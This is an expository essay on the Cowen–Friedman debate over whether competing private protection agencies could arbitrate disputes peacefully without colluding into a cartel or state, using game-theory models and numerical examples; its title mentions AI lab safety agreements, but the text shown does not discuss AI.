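# Can private protection agencies cooperate without forming a cartel? The Cowen–Friedman dispute and safety agreements between AI labs

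## Private protection, arbitration and the two ways they could fail

Anarcho-capitalism is the view that private firms and voluntary agreements could take over everything a state does, including policing, courts and lawmaking. Most defenders of free markets disagree because they think that markets need secure property and enforceable contracts, and that only a government can provide these. Anarcho-capitalists reply that people already buy protection, such as locks, burglar alarms and hired guards, and that firms could also sell the protection that governments now provide.

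In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), the economist David Friedman described a society without a state, in which private firms called protection agencies sell customers protection, investigation and the enforcement of their rights. Many agencies would operate in the same town, and customers could switch between them. Critics worried that the agencies would fight. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, raised a different worry in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). He argued that if agencies can cooperate well enough to keep the peace, they can also form a cartel, and that a cartel holding most of a society's weapons is effectively a state.

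### The stolen television

Friedman starts from the fact that firms often name a private arbitrator in their contracts to decide any dispute. Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham, in *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes*, cite a survey in which 79% of large American corporations had used arbitration during the previous three years. The arbitrator has no police of his own. Government courts now usually enforce his ruling, but Friedman points out that this is recent. Before that, a firm obeyed to protect its reputation, since nobody would sign another arbitration clause with a firm that had ignored the last ruling.

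Theft is harder to settle by arbitration because the victim has no contract with the thief, and the thief could only lose by agreeing to arbitrate. Friedman's solution is for their protection agencies to make the agreement instead.

In Friedman's example, he comes home, finds his television missing and calls his agency, Tannahelp Inc. A camera the agency installed in his living room has a picture of Joe Bock carrying the set out of the door. An agent asks Joe to return it, with ten dollars for the agency's trouble. Joe denies everything. The agent tells him that six large employees will collect the set in the morning. Joe answers that he has an agency too, Dawn Defense, and that its contract surely obliges it to protect him from men who break into his house.

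The novelist Ayn Rand rejected competing agencies because she expected a war at this point, but Friedman expects the agencies to telephone each other. If Tannahelp sends six men and Dawn Defense sends eight, someone may get hurt. Both firms might have to pay their men more for the risk and raise their rates, and Murbard Ltd., an aggressive newcomer, would then undercut them and take their customers. So Tannahelp proposes taking the dispute to a reputable arbitration firm. If the arbitrator clears Joe, Tannahelp pays an indemnity to him and to Dawn Defense. If the arbitrator finds him guilty, Dawn Defense stands aside while Tannahelp's men fetch the set.

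Friedman calls this a makeshift arrangement. He expects established agencies to foresee such clashes and sign contracts in advance, naming the court that would hear any dispute between their customers. In a later chapter, *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), he considers these contracts more attractive than two alternatives. One is open violence, which he thinks the least likely of the three because it is so expensive. The other is to negotiate case by case, with agencies telling customers beforehand that they will not shield them from legitimate punishment for real crimes.

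Although a murderer wants a lenient judge after the crime, nearly everybody wants a law against murder beforehand, including people who may one day break it, because they do not want to be murdered either. No other agency would sign an arbitration agreement with an agency that insisted on courts friendly to murderers. Friedman thinks that agency would then have to accept a reasonable court or become what this debate calls an outlaw agency, one that refuses arbitration or ignores the rulings. He expects outlaws to lose. Stolen goods are worth less to the thief than to their owner, so victims will pay more to defeat a thieves' agency than thieves will pay to keep it going.

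The courts would also be businesses, funded by fees from the agencies, and a court that sold its verdicts would soon lose its clients. Each pair of agencies could use a different court and a different code of law, though Friedman expects many to choose the same courts for convenience. An arbitration network is a group of agencies that follow common rules for settling their customers' disputes. Cowen and Friedman later disagreed about whether peace requires such a network or only contracts between pairs of agencies.

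### When customers want different laws

Two agencies whose customers want the same law have little to bargain about. Friedman's hard case is capital punishment, where one agency's customers want murderers executed and another's do not. A killing that involves both groups has to go either to a court that can impose the death penalty or to one that can't.

In Friedman's example, one agency's customers value a guarantee of the death penalty in disputes between the two agencies at $20,000 a year, meaning that their agency could charge them that much more for it. The other agency's customers value a guarantee against it at $40,000 a year. The second agency therefore pays the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without the death penalty. It raises its own rates by $35,000 in total and keeps $5,000 as profit. The first agency cuts its rates by $25,000 in total and also keeps $5,000. Each group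 of customers gains $5,000 as well, since one pays $35,000 for something worth $40,000 to it and the other receives $25,000 for giving up something worth $20,000. The two agencies and their two groups of customers thus share the $20,000 difference between the valuations equally.

If the figures had been reversed, the agencies would have chosen a court that allowed the death penalty. If the figures had been equal, Friedman suggests that the agencies might have chosen one court of each kind and assigned cases to them at random.

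This bargaining need not produce libertarian law. Friedman predicted that heroin would be legal in New York, where outlawing it would cost its opponents too much, and illegal in most other places. He also argued in *My Response to David Osterfeld* that a market for law tends towards efficient law, and that libertarian law will emerge only to the extent that the two coincide. Powell and Stringham (2009) note in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* that Friedman argued from efficiency, whereas Murray Rothbard, the other leading anarcho-capitalist of the early 1970s, argued from rights.

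Friedman concedes that agencies would provide too little protection for intellectual property, because its benefits reach many outsiders and two agencies have no reason to consider people who are customers of neither. In *Anarchy and Efficient Law* he also accepts that two agencies with no agreement must fall back on force, or on improvised talks to avoid it, so their opening terms depend on what each can threaten by refusing to name an arbitrator. He expects those terms to become harder to change over time, much as national borders do. The power to refuse arbitration matters because Cowen thinks a cartel of agencies would use it as a weapon.

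### Public goods and the weakness of cartels

A public good is a benefit that every member of a group enjoys, whether or not that member helped to pay for it. According to the standard argument, which Caplan and Stringham summarize and then dispute, law is a public good because everyone in a society with sound law benefits just by living there, and one more beneficiary adds no cost. Since nobody can exclude those who do not pay, each person is tempted to let others pay, and private firms would supply too little law or none. Friedman's scheme avoids much of this difficulty because an agency can sell protection to one customer and withhold it from the next. But if putting down an outlaw agency helps every honest agency, each would still rather leave the expense to the others.

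High prices are also a public good for the firms that charge them. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to raise prices, limit output, divide territory or keep others out, and collusion is making and keeping such agreements. Suppose ten bakers each sell 100 loaves a day at $2.20, and a loaf costs $2 to make. Each baker earns $20 a day. If they all agree to charge $3 and still sell the same number of loaves, each earns $100. Every baker benefits from the higher price, and each helps maintain it by not undercutting the others.

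Each baker can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. One who quietly offers loaves at $2.80 sells 200 and earns $160, while the other nine lose about eleven sales each. The others face the same temptation and have little reason to resist it once they suspect cheating. Secret price-cutting is the best-known reason why cartels collapse, and Caplan's *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) lists it with three others. A margin of a dollar a loaf attracts new bakers who are not bound by the agreement. Some existing bakers may refuse to join and sell more at just under the cartel's price. Members must also agree on how to divide the profits, and large firms often want to keep the existing shares while small ones want to grow.

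All four work without a court or a regulator, which is why anarcho-capitalists rely on forces like these when critics say that protection agencies would combine into a government. Friedman took that possibility more seriously than the risk of gang rule or of war between agencies. Part of his answer was that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might manage a conspiracy, but if there were 10,000, the customers of any group that began to behave like a government would hire someone else to protect them from it. He guessed that the true number would be closer to 10,000, because the record of police forces suggested to him that an agency with a million customers would already be far too large to be efficient. Murbard Ltd., the newcomer that makes a war too expensive for Tannahelp and Dawn Defense, would also make a cartel too expensive for them.

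Cowen answers that Murbard may never get started. A baker can sell bread whatever other bakers think of him, but an agency has little to sell if all other agencies ignore its decisions. The established agencies could therefore ruin a newcomer or a price-cutter by refusing to deal with it.

### The dilemma

In 1994 Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, accused anarcho-capitalists of believing two things that do not fit together: that agencies can supply public goods by cooperating, and that collusion, a public good for those same agencies, is impossible or unstable. "We cannot have it both ways," he wrote. The argument comes to a pair of conditionals:

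- If protection agencies can cooperate well enough to settle disputes and punish outlaws, they can also collude, and then tax and coerce as a state does.
- If protection agencies cannot cooperate well enough to collude, they cannot settle disputes or punish outlaws either, and they will fight.

Since agencies either can cooperate to that degree or cannot, a stateless society would end in a new state or in war.

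The weak point is the phrase "well enough". Cooperation varies in degree and kind, and peace may need less of it than a cartel does. A defender of anarcho-capitalism therefore has to describe an arrangement strong enough for arbitration but too weak for price-fixing, and give a reason to expect agencies to keep to it. One way is to argue that peace needs only contracts between pairs of agencies, with no body that could organise a boycott. Another is to argue that arbitration is self-enforcing, meaning that each agency gains by keeping the agreement as long as the others do, without outside punishment, whereas a cartel needs punishment to survive. Cowen has to show that few or no arrangements allow arbitration without also allowing price-fixing, and that agencies able to collude would do so despite the forces that break up ordinary cartels.

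The two sides also differ over how much proof is enough. Friedman said no system is perfectly safe and asked only whether a stateless society would be safer from a seizure of power than the present one, whose soldiers and police already hold most of the weapons. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, set a stricter standard. He agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that there was room for optimism about collusion. But he thought even a small chance of severe collusion would put most people off, because the harm would be very large and the benefits of fully private law were not obviously large.

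A dominant agency could also arise without collusion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Powell and Stringham summarise, Robert Nozick argued that one of many competing agencies would eventually become dominant. It could protect its customers from rivals whose methods put them at risk, and Nozick held that outlawing those rivals would violate nobody's rights if the agency compensated the people affected by protecting them itself. The result would be a minimal state that nobody planned. *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (Cowen and Sutter 2005) describes one way an agency could become dominant, in which customers leave agencies that back down and join those that win. Proving that agencies cannot form a cartel would not rule out dominance of this kind. Friedman has a separate reply to it, that customers will leave an agency that fights battles in their front yards.

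Friedman wrote most of his book between 1967 and 1973. In those years Rothbard published *Power and Market* and *For a New Liberty*, and a group of economists around James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock began to model life without government, mostly with gloomy results. Nozick's book followed in 1974. The exchange over cartels began with Cowen's 1992 article in *Economics and Philosophy*. Caplan circulated his critique in July 1993, and in 1994 the same journal published Friedman's reply, *Law as a Private Good*, and Cowen's rejoinder. In 1999 Cowen and the economist Daniel Sutter generalised the argument into what they called the paradox of cooperation, in which whatever lets a group cooperate for good ends also lets it collude. Caplan and Stringham (2003) answered in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* that Cowen had failed to distinguish self-enforcing agreements from others.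 Cowen and Sutter replied in 2005, accepting that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration but maintaining that the difference was smaller than their critics supposed.

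## Why two agencies would arbitrate instead of fighting

Friedman expects agencies to arbitrate because fighting costs too much. Cowen and Sutter accept that conflict is costly but point out that this only gives one of the two agencies a reason to give way, without determining which one.

### Two peaceful outcomes

They make the point with a game, a model in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. The players are two protection agencies, Able and Baker. A customer of Able claims that a customer of Baker violated her rights, and she wants redress. Each agency can challenge or back down. Able challenges by pressing its customer's claim, with force if necessary, and Baker challenges by defending the accused just as hard. If both challenge, they fight.

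Cowen and Sutter rank the outcomes for each agency from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). An agency does best if it challenges and the other backs down, and second best if both back down, since then there is no fight and no winner. A fight costs more than either agency has at stake in one dispute, so an agency that is challenged would rather yield than fight. The ranking is the same as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the table, Able's rank comes first.

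| | Baker challenges | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Able challenges** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Able backs down** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If Able expects Baker to challenge, it backs down, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. If Baker expects Able to back down, it challenges, because 4 is better than 3. Those choices form one equilibrium. In the other, Able challenges and Baker backs down. Both backing down is not an equilibrium, because either agency could then raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by challenging.

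Both equilibria are peaceful, but only one respects the owner's rights. Friedman gets his stolen television back if Dawn Defense backs down, but Joe Bock keeps it if Tannahelp does. Cowen and Sutter object that defenders of anarcho-capitalism have given no good reason to expect the outcome that respects rights. The high cost of war supports Friedman's prediction of peace, but it does not show that thieves would have to return what they took.

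### What an arbitrator adds

An agency that does not know whether its rival will yield has to guess. Suppose, for illustration, that the ranks are payoffs, although Cowen and Sutter use only their order. If Baker challenges half the time, Able expects 2.5 from challenging (the average of 1 and 4) and 2.5 from backing down (the average of 2 and 3). Able is indifferent, so it may as well challenge half the time too, which makes Baker indifferent in turn. In this third equilibrium, both agencies challenge in a quarter of disputes, which end in a fight, and each agency expects 2.5.

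Suppose that an arbitrator names the side that must yield and picks each side equally often. If both agencies obey, they never fight, and each gets 4 in half its disputes and 2 in the other half, for an average of 3. Neither gains by disobeying, so the arbitrator needs no police to enforce its rulings. An agency that has lost the ruling expects the other to challenge, so it gets 2 if it yields and 1 if it fights. An agency that has won expects the other to yield, so it gets 4 if it challenges and 3 if it backs down.

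Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Both players observe the same signal and base their actions on it, and neither gains by ignoring it while the other follows it. For example, drivers would stop at a red light even without a fine, because the cross traffic has a green one.

An arbitrator would keep the peace no better than a coin toss, but he can look at the evidence and tell the side in the wrong to yield. Cowen and Sutter grant that such rulings would protect people's rights and let both agencies stay in business.

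They add that ignoring the arbitrator is also still an equilibrium. Suppose Baker challenges whatever the ruling is. Able does best to back down even when it has won the case, because backing down gives it 2 and fighting gives it 1. As long as Able backs down, Baker has no reason to change. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium for the same reason. Arbitration makes a peaceful and just outcome possible, but agencies will reach it only if each expects the other to obey.

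The agencies must also be willing to go to the arbitrator. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020), in *Arbitration in Anarchy*, set three conditions for arbitration without a state: both sides must want to submit the dispute, both must want to comply with the settlement, and the arbitrator must gain from providing the service. In the illustration, an agency that expects 2.5 without arbitration will submit if it expects to win at least a quarter of its cases. An agency that profits from an unjust peace is the most likely to refuse. If Baker has fallen into the habit of yielding, for example, Able gets 4 every time and has no reason to accept a fair arbitrator who would give it an average of 3.

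### Meeting again and again

Two agencies in the same town would have many disputes. Sutter's *Asymmetric power relations and cooperation in anarchy* (1995) lists the conditions that help people cooperate without a government to enforce their agreements: they deal with each other repeatedly, care about the future, and can recognise one another. Under these conditions, an agency that defied one ruling would risk losing the benefit of arbitration in later disputes.

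Cowen and Sutter accept the folk theorem, the result that patient players with the right expectations can sustain most mutually beneficial outcomes in a repeated game. Those outcomes include fair arbitration but also many less fair arrangements, and the theorem does not predict which one the players will reach.

Repeated disputes also give agencies more reason to fight early, because an agency can fight to become the one others yield to, not just to win one customer's claim. Cowen and Sutter think the winner would then depend on relative strength.

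Suppose that one fight settles who will yield in the next twenty disputes. The winner then gets 4 in each of them and the loser gets 2. If the agencies are equally strong, each expects 1 from the fight and an average of 3 in each later dispute. An even-handed arbitrator gives each an average of 3 in all twenty-one disputes, so both prefer arbitration. If Able instead has a 60% chance of winning the fight, it expects 1 from the fight and 3.2 in each later dispute, for a total of 65. Arbitration gives it only 63, so Able will fight unless the arbitrator rules in its favour at least about 55% of the time.

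Baker, the weaker agency, prefers arbitration to fighting as long as it loses no more than about 64% of the rulings. The arbitrator can therefore follow the evidence only while Able wins between roughly 55% and 64% of them. He has more freedom when a fight would be worse for both agencies. If each side's payoff from fighting is −7 instead of 1, the range widens to between about 36% and 83%.

Ferejohn and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that a self-enforcing settlement must reflect how the parties would fare if they resumed fighting. This weakens the hope that arbitration would replace strength with evidence, but evidence can still influence the settlement, especially when both sides would lose a lot by fighting.

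### When fighting is cheap

The ranking depends on a fight costing more than the dispute is worth. Cowen and Sutter defend this assumption in a note, arguing that an agency that backs down may lose the customer concerned, but the profit from one customer is probably small compared with the cost of even a moderately violent clash. They add that if conflict were always fairly cheap, anarcho-capitalism would probably be quite violent.

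The illustration shows how quickly this happens when only the payoff from a fight changes. At −7, agencies without an arbitrator challenge one time in ten, and 1% of disputes end in a fight. That share rises to 25% at a payoff of 1 and 44% at 1.5. Above 2, fighting is better than yielding, so each agency challenges whatever it expects the other to do. At 2.5, both agencies get 2.5 in every dispute, although they would each get 3 if both backed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

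An arbitrator cannot solve this problem in a single dispute, because an agency told to yield would get 2 by obeying and 2.5 by fighting. Agencies that meet often could still keep to arbitration, because it would give them an average of 3, more than the 2.5 from fighting. They would obey a ruling against them only to keep the benefits of later arbitration, so the agreement would depend on a threat to stop arbitrating with anyone who disobeys.

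How expensive fighting looks depends on what an agency would lose by giving way. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of $100 a year and would stay for ten years. Losing her costs at most $1,000, which is probably less than the cost of one injured employee. If fifty other customers also leave because the agency gave way, the loss could exceed $50,000, and a fight may look cheap. Some customers may leave an agency that fights, as Friedman expects, and others may leave one that keeps backing down, as Cowen and Sutter expect. How often agencies fought would depend on which group was larger.

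### Unequal strength

A fight can also ruin one agency while doing the other little harm. If fighting gives the stronger agency, Able, a payoff of 2.5 and the weaker one, Baker, a payoff of 1, Able challenges no matter what Baker does, and Baker always yields. The only remaining equilibrium is peaceful, but Baker's customers have no effective rights against Able's. A single ruling against Able would not change this, because Able does better by fighting than by obeying.

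The same reasoning can also favor victims, who Friedman argues would pay more to win than thieves would. If that extra money makes a fight worthwhile for the victim's agency but not for the thief's, the only equilibrium is for the thief's agency to yield. Friedman's case therefore holds only if differences in what the two sides have at stake matter more than differences in their strength.

Sutter modelled the case where the gap in strength is widest, between an agency and a single person. He considers a region with several agencies and many individuals, each of whom is either a client of one agency or independent. An agency makes a profit *v* on a typical client. One individual would prefer another agency or none, and staying out is worth *s* to him. If *s* is larger than *v*, he gains more by staying out than the agency loses. But the agency is stronger, so it may be able to force him to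 pay anyway.

Sutter assumes that the agencies do not collude and leaves aside disputes between them, so his result does not depend on a cartel. He shows that agencies may have so much more power than individuals that they become exploitative gangs. His main contribution is to extend the model to include protections that let individuals keep a fairly equal share of rights despite their weakness. He found mixed evidence that these protections work in real situations that resemble his model, such as competition between governments.

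His result matters for disputes between agencies because Friedman relies on customers to discipline agencies that fight. Shoppers can change grocers partly because a government protects them from the grocer. Sutter argues that a stateless society would itself have to secure the freedom to change agencies, and that advocates of such a society have not adequately explained how it would.

Agencies can also buy strength. In the model of Ferejohn and colleagues, every player starts weak and can pay to become strong before meeting a random opponent in a contest for a prize. Fighting costs a strong player less than a weak one, and a strong player who fights a weak one takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth 10, strength costs 6, and a fight costs a strong player 1 and a weak player 4. Their formulas imply that without arbitration 65% of players buy strength and weak players fight two times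 in seven. On average nobody gains anything, because arming and fighting cost as much as the players win.

They then add an arbitrator who can tell who is strong. More players buy strength, because arbitration means they lose less by contesting the prize and strength gives them an advantage before the arbitrator. Weak players who have learned nothing new about their opponents become less likely to fight. Ferejohn and colleagues could not establish in general whether the total number of fights rises or falls. They do show that an option to arbitrate can leave a society more heavily armed, which matters if its agencies might one day turn their weapons on their customers.

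Research on relations between states describes a similar trap. According to *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, the risk of war determines how far states can agree to limit their arms, because paying for deterrence makes peace less valuable to them, which makes their neighbours less secure. Simulations give mixed results on whether unequal power itself makes matters worse. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) report the effect named in their title, *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*. But in other simulations, built on games from international relations, unequal power helped cooperators survive, especially when they could choose their partners. Agencies that could decline to deal with a bully would be closer to the second case.

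### More than a rule of the road

Caplan and Stringham argue that agencies which want to arbitrate face only a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by doing what the others do. The usual example is driving on the right. Nobody wants to be the only driver on the left, so the rule needs no members, judges or penalties. Cowen and Sutter reply that arbitration takes far more organisation than that. Drivers do not care which side everyone uses, but Able and Baker each want the other to yield.

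A network has to decide which agencies belong to it, who may serve as an arbitrator and which rules the arbitrators will apply. It has to keep making these decisions because new agencies open, customers run into agencies outside the network when they travel, and arbitrators retire or misapply the rules. Some agency will eventually defy a ruling, and the network then needs a way to punish or expel it. The network therefore has procedures for admitting members, setting rules and imposing penalties, and Cowen and Sutter fear that it could use them for other purposes.

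In Friedman's model, each pair of agencies signs its own contract, so the agencies don't all have to join one agreement. Sterpan (2011), in *David Friedman's Model of Privatized Justice*, expects the codes of law in these contracts to become fairly similar, because negotiating a different code with every partner is expensive. Twenty agencies in one town would need at most 190 contracts. Ten thousand agencies would form almost 50 million pairs, though most pairs would rarely or never have a dispute.

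Contracts between pairs of agencies can cover everything on Cowen and Sutter's list. The two agencies choose each other, name a court and accept its code, and either can end the contract if the other defies a ruling. But the penalty is weaker, because an agency that cheats one partner loses only that partner unless the others hear of it and decide for themselves that it is a bad risk. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly news travels and how much each contract is worth. If it is not enough, the agencies will have a reason to set up a common body.

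Criminal organisations have sometimes chosen arbitration over fighting. Ferejohn and colleagues recount that the Five Families of the New York mafia created the Commission after a gang war in the 1930s. Earlier, a single "boss of bosses" had settled disputes, but the position was so profitable that rivals kept fighting over it. The Commission brought together the heads of the five families, Al Capone from Chicago and the head of the Buffalo mafia. Violence between families continued, but Ferejohn and colleagues think the Commission reduced it somewhat. They also think, based on anecdotal evidence, that mafia arbitrators judge which party is stronger and rule accordingly. The families had a reason for peace that agencies in a stateless society would lack, since open fighting attracted the police. Even so, they were armed competitors who set up arbitration without a state to enforce it, and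 the Commission also divided up their territories.

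## How an arbitration network could enforce a cartel

The mafia's Commission settled disputes and divided up territories. In *Law as a Public Good*, Cowen gave a reason to expect these two tasks to go together, starting from how protection differs from most industries.

### An industry whose competitors need one another

Cowen calls protection a network industry, meaning one in which a firm must cooperate with its competitors to sell its product at all. Caplan, who summarised Cowen's 1992 argument before criticising it, gives credit cards as an example. The banks that issue Visa cards compete for customers, but they all need Visa's central computer and shops that accept the card. Supermarkets have no such reason to deal with each other. Cowen accepts that private cartels usually collapse, but thinks most of the known failures involved firms with no common network to lose. Caplan and Stringham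 deny that the evidence supports him, and cite case studies of networks from before and after the arrival of antitrust law.

In his 1994 rejoinder, Cowen listed four features that make protection especially vulnerable to collusion:

- Customers avoid an agency whose decisions the other agencies ignore.
- Agencies with different laws must agree on one final decision when their customers clash.
- A network of cooperating agencies could use force to keep its hold on the market.
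- The network is stable only if it can put down outlaw agencies by force, and it could use the same force against members that break a cartel agreement.

Cowen concludes that customers would stay with a dominant network even when a newcomer was cheaper, because they would not want to pay an agency that every other agency in town ignores. A supermarket shopper, by contrast, does not mind buying from Safeway while it fights a price war with another supermarket.

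A hypothetical example shows how much this protects a cartel. Suppose serving a customer costs an agency $300 a year, and ten established agencies of equal size agree to charge $440. A newcomer offers the same service for $320. Each year one customer in twenty has a claim worth $3,000, and the established agencies refuse to recognise any claim the newcomer brings. Switching would save a customer $120 a year but lose her an average of $150 in compensation, so she stays. To win her, the newcomer would have to charge less than $290, which is below its costs. The ten agencies could charge up to $450 before a newcomer selling at cost became the better buy, whereas a cartel of bakers has no such margin because an outsider's bread is as good as theirs.

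The size of the margin depends on how often people need redress. If only one customer in a hundred suffered such a wrong each year, each customer's expected loss would be $30, and the agencies could charge no more than $330. Caplan thinks that crimes with victims are surprisingly rare in any one place, which supports the lower figure. But thieves would soon learn which agencies' customers could not get their property back, and would rob them more often.

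The example assumes that a dominant network already exists. In the 1992 article, the network grows because people prefer to belong to a common legal system. Cowen also considered a single dominant firm, which might arise by conquest or because the residents of an area join the strongest agency there.

Disputes need one final decision because agencies' laws can conflict. Suppose one agency promises its customers that they may keep lost property they find, and another promises that owners can always reclaim theirs. When a customer of the first finds a ring that belongs to a customer of the second, one agency must break its promise, so the two have to agree in advance which rule will apply. Cowen calls this quality collusion, because the agencies stop competing over part of what they sell. Caplan objects that customers want an orderly settlement, so agencies that provide one are improving their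 product, and an agency that broke the agreement would only hurt itself. He seems right about the agreement itself, but Cowen can accept that customers benefit. Cowen's concern is what else agencies could do once they have contracts and regularly deal with one another over common rules.

Unlike a credit card network, a network of protection agencies can use force. Visa can expel a bank but cannot arrest the people who then open accounts there, whereas protection agencies could arrest the customers of an agency they had expelled. Friedman accepts that a network of agencies could use aggressive force to dominate the market, though he doubts that it would.

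Cowen's argument depends mostly on the last feature, the network's ability to punish an agency that refuses arbitration. Without it, agencies would profit from refusing. Cowen thinks any sanction strong enough to prevent this would also work against an agency that had only charged lower prices. He made the same point in reverse in 1992, in a passage that Caplan quotes: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly."

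### From shared courts to taxes

Suppose the ten agencies first agree to use the same courts. Their customers benefit because disputes end in rulings instead of fights. The agencies could then take further steps, each of which would weaken one of the forces that break up ordinary cartels.

The member agencies could start by keeping out newcomers. Cowen and Sutter imagine a new agency called Young Guns. The members vote not to admit it, and a network rule forbids them to arbitrate with outsiders. In every dispute, they demand that Young Guns back down. It must then either pay for constant fighting or give in and fail to protect its customers. In an ordinary market such as baking, high prices attract new firms, but they would not attract new agencies that expected this treatment.

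A milder method would be to offer Young Guns arbitration before someone instructed to favour members. Cowen and Sutter suggest that the arbitrator would give Young Guns just enough to prevent a fight. In the game between Able and Baker, an agency that always yields gets 2, and an agency with a fair arbitrator gets an average of 3. If the arbitrator ruled for Young Guns one time in ten, it would average 2.2. It would therefore do better to accept his rulings than to yield every time, although its customers would lose nine cases in ten whatever the evidence.

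An established agency might refuse to join a price agreement and sell for slightly less. Bakers cannot stop another baker from doing this, but the network can expel the agency, which then faces the same treatment as Young Guns.

Members could also use the threat of expulsion to change each other's laws. In Cowen and Sutter's example, one agency lets its customers grow, buy and use drugs, while all the others enforce prohibition. If a two-thirds vote is enough to expel a member, the majority can tell that agency to ban drugs or leave. In Friedman's market for law, the prohibitionists would have to pay the agency to change its rule, and would fail if its customers valued their freedom more. With a vote, they can get the ban without paying. Such votes would undermine Friedman's argument that the market tends towards efficient law, even if the network never fixed a price.

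Secret discounts are harder to stop. Cowen and Sutter concede that an arbitration network may be unable to fix prices, at least at first, because price-cutting may be hard to see, expelling a member has drawbacks for the network, and several agencies might defect together.

The network can ruin one agency that defects, but it would struggle to ruin five that leave together. Using the same invented figures, suppose that five of the ten agencies leave, cut their price to $320 and arbitrate among themselves. A customer who goes with them loses only her claims against the half of the town that stayed behind, so her expected loss falls from $150 to $75. She still saves $120, so she goes.

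Cowen expects the network to be able to divide the market into exclusive territories, which would make cheating easier to see because patrols on another agency's streets are harder to hide than a discount. Members would also agree not to deal with new firms or with firms that had broken the agreement. Cowen concludes that these two groups, which usually break down cartels, could then win no share of the market.

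The members would still have to agree on who gets what. Caplan doubts that a network has any special ability to solve this problem. Members could quarrel over territories just as they could over profits. But they are used to accepting a third party's decisions, so they could ask an arbitrator to divide the territories.

The final step is taxation. An agency with a territory to itself can raise its price, but residents can still refuse to buy. If the agency forces them to pay, the price becomes a tax. Cowen and Sutter argue that this removes the remaining reason for discounts, because residents can no longer refuse to pay. Governments may still compete by offering lower taxes, as they do today.

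Cowen and Sutter call this part of their account more speculative, and it is the weakest part. Refusing to arbitrate with Young Guns takes a vote and some firmness, whereas taxing a town takes armed employees willing to use force against people who were customers the year before, and other agencies willing to let it happen. Cowen and Sutter explain well how a network could keep rivals out, but less well how its members would come to agree on taxing everyone. They reply that entry barriers create the conditions in which a government is likely to evolve, even if the network is not organised enough to collude at the start.

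### Whether outlaws fail without punishment

Friedman answered Cowen in 1994, and Cowen's rejoinder responds to three of his points. One was that a network would not need to use or threaten violence against agencies that refuse to cooperate. Such agencies have to settle their conflicts by fighting, which is expensive, so the others can let them go out of business. If this is right, the network never develops the means of punishment that a cartel would need.

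Cowen agreed that outlaws would not prosper but disagreed about the reason. Competition might even help an outlaw agency, which could attract business by promising never to hand over a guilty customer for trial or imprisonment. In a note, Cowen added that Friedman seemed to imagine only outlaws that settle every dispute by brute force. An agency that arbitrated ordinary disputes and sheltered its customers only from serious charges would have fewer fights to pay for.

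Cowen thinks the network would have to stop an agency like this, either by threatening violence or by branding it a renegade and cutting off all relations with it. He argues that the same measures could enforce collusion.

Competition would partly punish an outlaw agency even if the other agencies didn't coordinate. Any agency that saw the outlaw ignore rulings would have its own reason to stop arbitrating with it. The outlaw's honest customers would then have trouble recovering stolen property, and many would leave, while its thieves would have less reason to leave.

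Suppose the remaining thieves take goods worth $3,000 a year from the customers of each of twenty agencies, $60,000 in all, and closing the outlaw down would cost $50,000. The goods are worth perhaps $20,000 to the thieves, so they could pay the outlaw at most that much to defend them. Friedman's claim that victims will outspend thieves is true of the twenty agencies together, but no single agency would spend $50,000 just to save its customers $3,000 a year, though one might do it for its reputation. Otherwise the twenty would have to share the cost, which takes the kind of agreement that worries Cowen.

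Friedman's reply is therefore strongest for an agency whose customers are mostly honest, because they have the most to lose when other agencies stop dealing with it. It is weaker for a small agency that serves only criminals. But even if other agencies jointly attack thieves, they need not go on to attack price-cutters. Caplan argues against Cowen that agencies have a selfish reason to shun thieves but none to shun a cheaper competitor.

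### Many agencies and few final courts

Friedman also argued, as he had in his book, that the agencies would be too numerous to collude easily. He had guessed that the United States would have around 10,000.

Cowen replied that today's police forces and local governments still collude, even though there are very many of them. He thought that the number of places where a dispute can finally end matters, not the number of police forces, and he expected there to be few such places.

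The comparison with today's police shows that thousands of separate forces can act as parts of one system. But those forces operate under existing governments that can tell them to cooperate, so the comparison does not show that independent firms would create such a system themselves.

The claim about final courts is stronger, but it needs a reason why disputes would end in only a few courts. In Friedman's system, each pair of agencies can name a different court, and one court is enough for a dispute between two parties. But suppose a customer of one agency steals a car, a customer of another buys it in good faith, and the owner is a customer of a third. Each pair of agencies has its own contract, so three courts may have a say, and they may disagree about who keeps the car. To settle which ruling prevails, the agencies could write a rule for such cases into each contract or all accept one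 higher court. Cowen's argument applies if they choose the higher court.

A higher court has no police, so it could not tax anyone itself, but it would be useful to a cartel because it is easy to watch. Cowen and Sutter suggest that a network could threaten to stop hiring any arbitrator who hears cases for outsiders. Cheating on a cartel is normally hard to detect, but an arbitrator who took such cases would be much easier to notice than an agency offering a secret discount. With three final courts and 10,000 agencies, the network would need to watch only the three courts. An outsider could set up a fourth, but its rulings would have little effect unless members obeyed them.

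Cowen also applied his dilemma to the number of agencies, arguing that if there are too many to form a cartel, there are too many to punish outlaws. Neither he nor Friedman can rely on numbers alone, because their effect depends on the disputed question of whether outlaws fail without joint punishment. If they do, having many agencies prevents collusion without harming order. If they have to be punished jointly, having many agencies makes both collusion and order harder to achieve.

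Cowen's last answer was that many small agencies would produce several local cartels instead of a national one. "Rather than a united Europe, we will have the Swiss confederacy," he wrote. He accepted that a smaller government might be better or worse than a large one, but insisted it would still be a government. He also expected small governments to merge over time, as he thought they had throughout history.

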